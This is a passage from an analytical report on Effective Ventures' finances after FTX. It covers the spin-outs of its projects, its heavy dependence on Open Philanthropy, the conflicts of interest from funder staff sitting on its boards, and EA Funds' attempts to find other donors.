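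Projects leaving EV UK don't directly explain the rest of the fall in income. CEA and EA Funds were both still part of EV UK throughout the year, but CEA's income fell by 19%, and income for EA Funds' grants fell by 61%, from £4.3m to £1.7m. Some donors to EA Funds may have given through EV US instead, or through Giving What We Can's platform after it became independent.

### What was left

By the end of June 2025, EV UK's main remaining projects were CEA and EA Funds. It also owned Wytham Abbey, which it intended to sell, and held £1.0m in the fund for 80,000 Hours, which had left EV UK three months earlier. Its future rent commitments had fallen from £3.5m to £55,261 in a year, mainly because it had transferred one lease and was about to transfer another. Two Oxford research institutes that had shared its offices, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, had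 closed.

Much less is public about the reserves of EV US. In June 2022 it had £44.4m, of which £28.2m was restricted and £16.2m unrestricted. Subtracting £2.1m of cryptocurrency, as EV UK did when it calculated the combined figure, leaves free reserves of £14.1m. EV US was therefore in a stronger position than EV UK shortly before FTX failed, although much of its unrestricted money was in stock-market funds. By June 2024 its net assets had fallen to $30.7m, according to the tax return published by ProPublica, but that total doesn't show how much EV US was free to spend.

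Neither charity had closed by 29 January 2026, when a trustee signed EV UK's FY25 accounts. At that time, the trustees expected to finish the spin-outs within the coming year and to wind EV UK down "in 2026 or beyond", a year later than they had first forecast. EV UK's FY26 accounts are not due until the end of March 2027, so its filings do not yet show whether it completed the spin-outs in 2026 or what it did with the money from Wytham Abbey.

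## Was it a problem to depend on one funder?

Critics raised four objections to Effective Ventures' reliance on Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy withdrew, many projects could end at once. Its priorities could shape projects even if nobody gave instructions. Grantees might avoid criticising it, and its staff sat on the boards of the charities it funded.

Much of this criticism appears in *Doing EA Better*, a January 2023 post of more than 20,000 words by about ten anonymous members of the movement calling themselves ConcernedEAs. The usual defence of a dominant funder is that it provides money the projects would not otherwise have. Without Open Philanthropy's £98.8m, EV UK's projects would probably have been much smaller, and not necessarily more independent.

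### If the funder left

ConcernedEAs wrote that the movement's projects relied on the wealth of a few people in technology and cryptocurrency, and that "such a small number of points of failure" had caused serious trouble when FTX collapsed.

EV UK's trustees had a plan in case Open Philanthropy stopped funding its projects, which Effective Ventures described in the FY23 accounts and repeated in FY25. The trustees worked closely with several Open Philanthropy grantmakers and expected "ample warning" before funding for a project ended, so that they could scale the work down. The plan did not include finding a replacement donor.

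FTX collapsed without warning, and the trustees responded by finding new donors, cutting plans and tightening financial controls so that a project that lost its funding could wind down in an orderly way. But FTX had provided only 3.6% of EV UK's income over two years, and Open Philanthropy, a far larger donor, was still giving when FTX failed. If Open Philanthropy had stopped, EV UK would have had no other donor of similar size to turn to.

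The next table gives a rough idea of how long five projects could have continued without new income. It compares their balances at EV UK in June 2024 with their spending over the previous year, in £ million.

| Project | Balance | FY24 spending | Months covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 6.1 | 4.4 | 17 |
| Non-Trivial | 0.7 | 0.6 | 15 |
| CEA | 7.0 | 7.3 | 12 |
| GovAI | 1.1 | 2.4 | 6 |
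| Forethought | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6 |

Some projects also had money at EV US, which would have kept them running longer. But EV UK was still waiting for £1.8m from Open Philanthropy at that date. If funding had suddenly stopped, 80,000 Hours could probably have lasted long enough to look for other donors, while GovAI would have needed the warning the trustees were counting on.

Open Philanthropy's grantmakers could not guarantee that warning, because most of the money was not theirs. Open Philanthropy says that Good Ventures has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy's research and recommendations. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave some causes. A good relationship with a grantmaker therefore gave only partial protection, since the donors could change their minds about a whole field. EV UK still received another £7.1m from Open Philanthropy in FY25.

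### Influence without instructions

ConcernedEAs also argued that the movement's priorities matched its donors' interests suspiciously well. They noted that artificial intelligence is the threat most interesting to people who made their fortunes in computing. They accepted that the match might be a coincidence and the priorities might be right. The match is weak evidence of influence, because a donor who already worries about AI will look for projects that address that concern.

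EA Funds provided better evidence in August 2023, when it announced a plan to separate from Open Philanthropy. Its head wrote that several of his fund managers had wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in grant decisions than he thought necessary. The Open Philanthropy grantmaker assessing EA Funds didn't think it necessary either, and Open Philanthropy had not asked the managers to defer to it.

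Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, may have had a similar effect on it. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) introduces a podcast interview with Habryka, of Lightcone Infrastructure, who believes that Good Ventures' concern for public relations has stifled Open Philanthropy. If he is right, a charity could lose support because its work might embarrass the donor, even if the grantmakers thought the work was good.

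Donors sometimes influenced EV openly. EV said in its *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* that its board had decided to sell the house after input from the project's major donors. It later added that the proceeds would go to "high-impact charities", without naming them.

As one remedy, the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer suggested that the movement should make funding decisions collectively within five years, after testing different voting methods on small pots of money. *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, a reply to proposals of this kind, calls large-scale democratic control "at best confused and at worst highly destructive". The point in its title is strong, since nobody can compel Moskovitz and Tuna to let others allocate their fortune. But their right to choose has no bearing on whether charities defer to them too much.

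### Fear of criticising the funder

ConcernedEAs hid their names because they feared for their careers and their chances of future funding. Open Philanthropy dominated funding for work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), so a researcher it turned down had few alternatives. ConcernedEAs later said they would probably stay anonymous until they saw "costly signals" that people could make deep criticisms safely.

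Their most specific example was *Democratising Risk*, a paper by Cremer and Luke Kemp that criticised some of the movement's thinking about existential risk. ConcernedEAs wrote that several senior figures in the field had tried to prevent its publication, mostly for fear of offending powerful funders. ConcernedEAs also believed that prominent funders were sincere when they said they welcomed a range of views, but saw few deeply critical projects win grants.

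Having several funders would not entirely remove the problem. In *More centralisation*, a researcher recalls finding it harder to say that work on wild animal welfare was unpromising, because saying so could have hurt Rethink Priorities' funding for the subject. That pressure can arise wherever an employer depends on a donor, even a small one, for a particular line of work.

*Criticism thread*, a post inviting complaints about Open Philanthropy, observes that there were few specific ones on the movement's online forum. People may have been afraid to criticise Open Philanthropy, but they may also have been satisfied with it, or outsiders may have known too little about its grants to criticise them. EA Funds treated the problem as real and hoped that separation would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Its head thought that Open Philanthropy would benefit too. These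 sources give evidence that people held back in case Open Philanthropy took money away from critics, but none describes it doing so.

### Open Philanthropy staff on the boards

Claire Zabel, who ran an Open Philanthropy programme that funded EV projects, was a trustee of EV UK until March 2024. Her Open Philanthropy colleague Eli Rose joined the board in February 2024 and was one of three trustees in FY25. According to Effective Ventures, both had "significant influence" over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions on EV projects.

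The overlap between funder and board drew most attention over Wytham Abbey. Claire Zabel was both an EV UK trustee and the grant investigator, the person at Open Philanthropy who examined the request. She said in response that large funders commonly sit on the boards of organisations they support. She had joined the board partly because of "synergies between the roles", including her work investigating EV grants. The leaders of both organisations knew about both roles, and EV did not pay her.

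*It is good for EA funders to have seats on boards of orgs* adds that a board seat lets a funder ask questions as decisions arise, and perhaps attach fewer conditions to its grants. A commenter on the post answered that trustees must act in the charity's interests, and quoted Charity Commission guidance that their duty is not to serve "the personal interests of supporters, funders or donors". A grantmaker, however, has to compare the charity with every other applicant. The commenter thought that the donor could often waive the conflict between these roles. But the donor can accept only the risk that its grantmaker will be too generous to the charity. The risk that a trustee will be too accommodating to the donor falls on the charity, so the donor cannot waive it.

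Zabel had no obvious financial motive, but she had the difficulty of owing duties both in her job at Open Philanthropy and as a board member. Open Philanthropy defines a conflict of interest as a conflict between a person's private interests and their official responsibilities there, and an unpaid board seat that she took partly for her job may not meet that definition.

Zabel's own account of the Wytham Abbey grant suggests that her dual role mattered. Open Philanthropy had discussed how the purchase would reflect on itself but had given too little thought to its effect on the wider movement, which Zabel called her mistake and said she regretted. The argument for her dual role was that it would bring a trustee's knowledge into funding decisions. As a trustee of the charity buying the house, she was well placed to raise the question of the charity's reputation.

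The American board had closer ties to Open Philanthropy. When Effective Ventures announced in 2023 that Rose and Zachary Robinson had joined the EV US board, a commenter pointed out that all four of its trustees were current or former Open Philanthropy staff, and called this "a conflict of interest nightmare". Rose was the only one still working there. Effective Ventures said it was looking for more trustees for both boards.

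The commenter who cited the Charity Commission suggested that having one trustee out of five linked to the funder was close to acceptable, but that having one on a smaller board would be a problem. EV UK's board in FY25 did not meet that standard.

EV UK relied mainly on disclosure to guard against conflicts of interest. It kept a conflicts register, asked for declarations at meetings, required trustees to disclose conflicts when they passed written resolutions, and trained new trustees on conflicts. Under these rules, the other trustees learn about a conflict, but the rules alone do not keep the conflicted trustee out of the decision. Effective Ventures stated that Gruban stayed out of grants to his former organisation, but did not say the same about Rose and decisions involving Open Philanthropy. If Rose did withdraw from those decisions, only two trustees remained to make them.

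### The search for other donors

By 2023, EA Funds had become closely tied to Open Philanthropy. Over the previous year, Open Philanthropy had paid all of EA Funds' operating budget and a substantial part of the budgets of two of its four funds, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the movement itself. The chairs of both funds worked at Open Philanthropy under Zabel. She was also an EV UK trustee and advised the head of EA Funds in that role.

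Open Philanthropy staff proposed the separation. Both chairs were to step down, and the head of EA Funds would meet with a trustee from outside Open Philanthropy instead of with Zabel. For six months, Open Philanthropy would replace its fixed grant with $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5m for each of the two funds. It would not match gifts from the very largest donors, because Zabel thought matching those gifts could make the funds more dependent on those donors.

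The offer worked well for the Long-Term Future Fund, which EA Funds had expected to raise about $720,000 in six months. According to an update posted with the EA Funds announcement, the fund had used the full match by 21 December 2023, so it must have attracted at least $1.75m in under five months. Even so, two-thirds of the resulting $5.25m came from Open Philanthropy.

Independence also had drawbacks. Even with matching, EA Funds expected the two funds to fall $7.4m short of what they could usefully spend over the six months, so they would have to reject projects they thought deserved support. The head of EA Funds also expected to spend much more time raising money.

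Open Philanthropy was still paying for the staff who handled the grants in 2025. Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* records $602,000 given that January for EA Funds' running costs.

For FY26, EA Funds planned to focus on donors giving between $1,000 and $50,000 a year. Matching the $602,000 would take 13 donors giving $50,000 each, or 602 giving $1,000 each. Smaller donors may not protect much against a fall in technology shares. EA Funds partly blamed its earlier drop in donations on weak technology shares and cryptocurrency prices, and Good Ventures' money also comes from a technology fortune. EV UK ran no formal fundraising appeals in FY25.

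EA Funds then merged with CEA on 1 July 2025. The day before, its operating fund at EV UK had a deficit of £141,442, which CEA agreed to cover. In their merger announcement, EA Funds and CEA acknowledged "some tension" between consolidating and diversifying their funding, but judged that the benefits of a shared strategy and greater stability outweighed this. They planned to hire fundraisers and write a fundraising strategy. The merger partly undid the earlier separation, because CEA also appears to depend heavily on Open Philanthropy.

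Judging roughly from EV UK's FY25 figures, Open Philanthropy probably provided more than half of CEA's income there. CEA's income was £6.1m. Apart from Open Philanthropy's grants and money for regranting, EV UK received only £2.5m from all sources, which would be less than half of CEA's income even if all of it went to CEA. Open Philanthropy's share could be lower if some of its grants went into EA Funds' grantmaking pots.

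### Did the spin-outs reduce dependence?

The spin-outs gave each project its own board and legal identity, which protects it from the other projects' liabilities. A commenter on *More centralisation* compares the danger to a church where one congregation's debts consume the assets of eleven others. EV's projects had faced a similar risk when the FTX estate could bring claims against the two charities that housed them all. However, the spun-out projects also lost access to shared funds, such as the £1.54m of unrestricted money that EV UK used to cover the deficits of Atlas and Project Solve.

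In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, William MacAskill estimated that Open Philanthropy allocated about 70% of the money for building the movement, and that anyone planning a project that cost $1m a year or more would probably need its support. He leaned towards more decentralisation. Spin-outs decentralise management, but 80,000 Hours and GovAI could each have an independent board and still rely on the same grantmaker. In May 2024 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, also made a grant towards CEA's costs of leaving EV US.

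By late 2025 Open Philanthropy was publicly encouraging others to give. Its November newsletter highlighted an article by its chief executive and its director of partnerships on why AI safety and security needed more philanthropy (Open Philanthropy, 2025). The following month, jenn (2025), in *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, called for a more open discussion of who makes funding decisions and on what basis. The post also discussed people who work in the AI industry. Their donations could make GovAI less dependent on Open Philanthropy but would create a new conflict of interest, because GovAI studies how AI developers should behave and how governments should regulate them.
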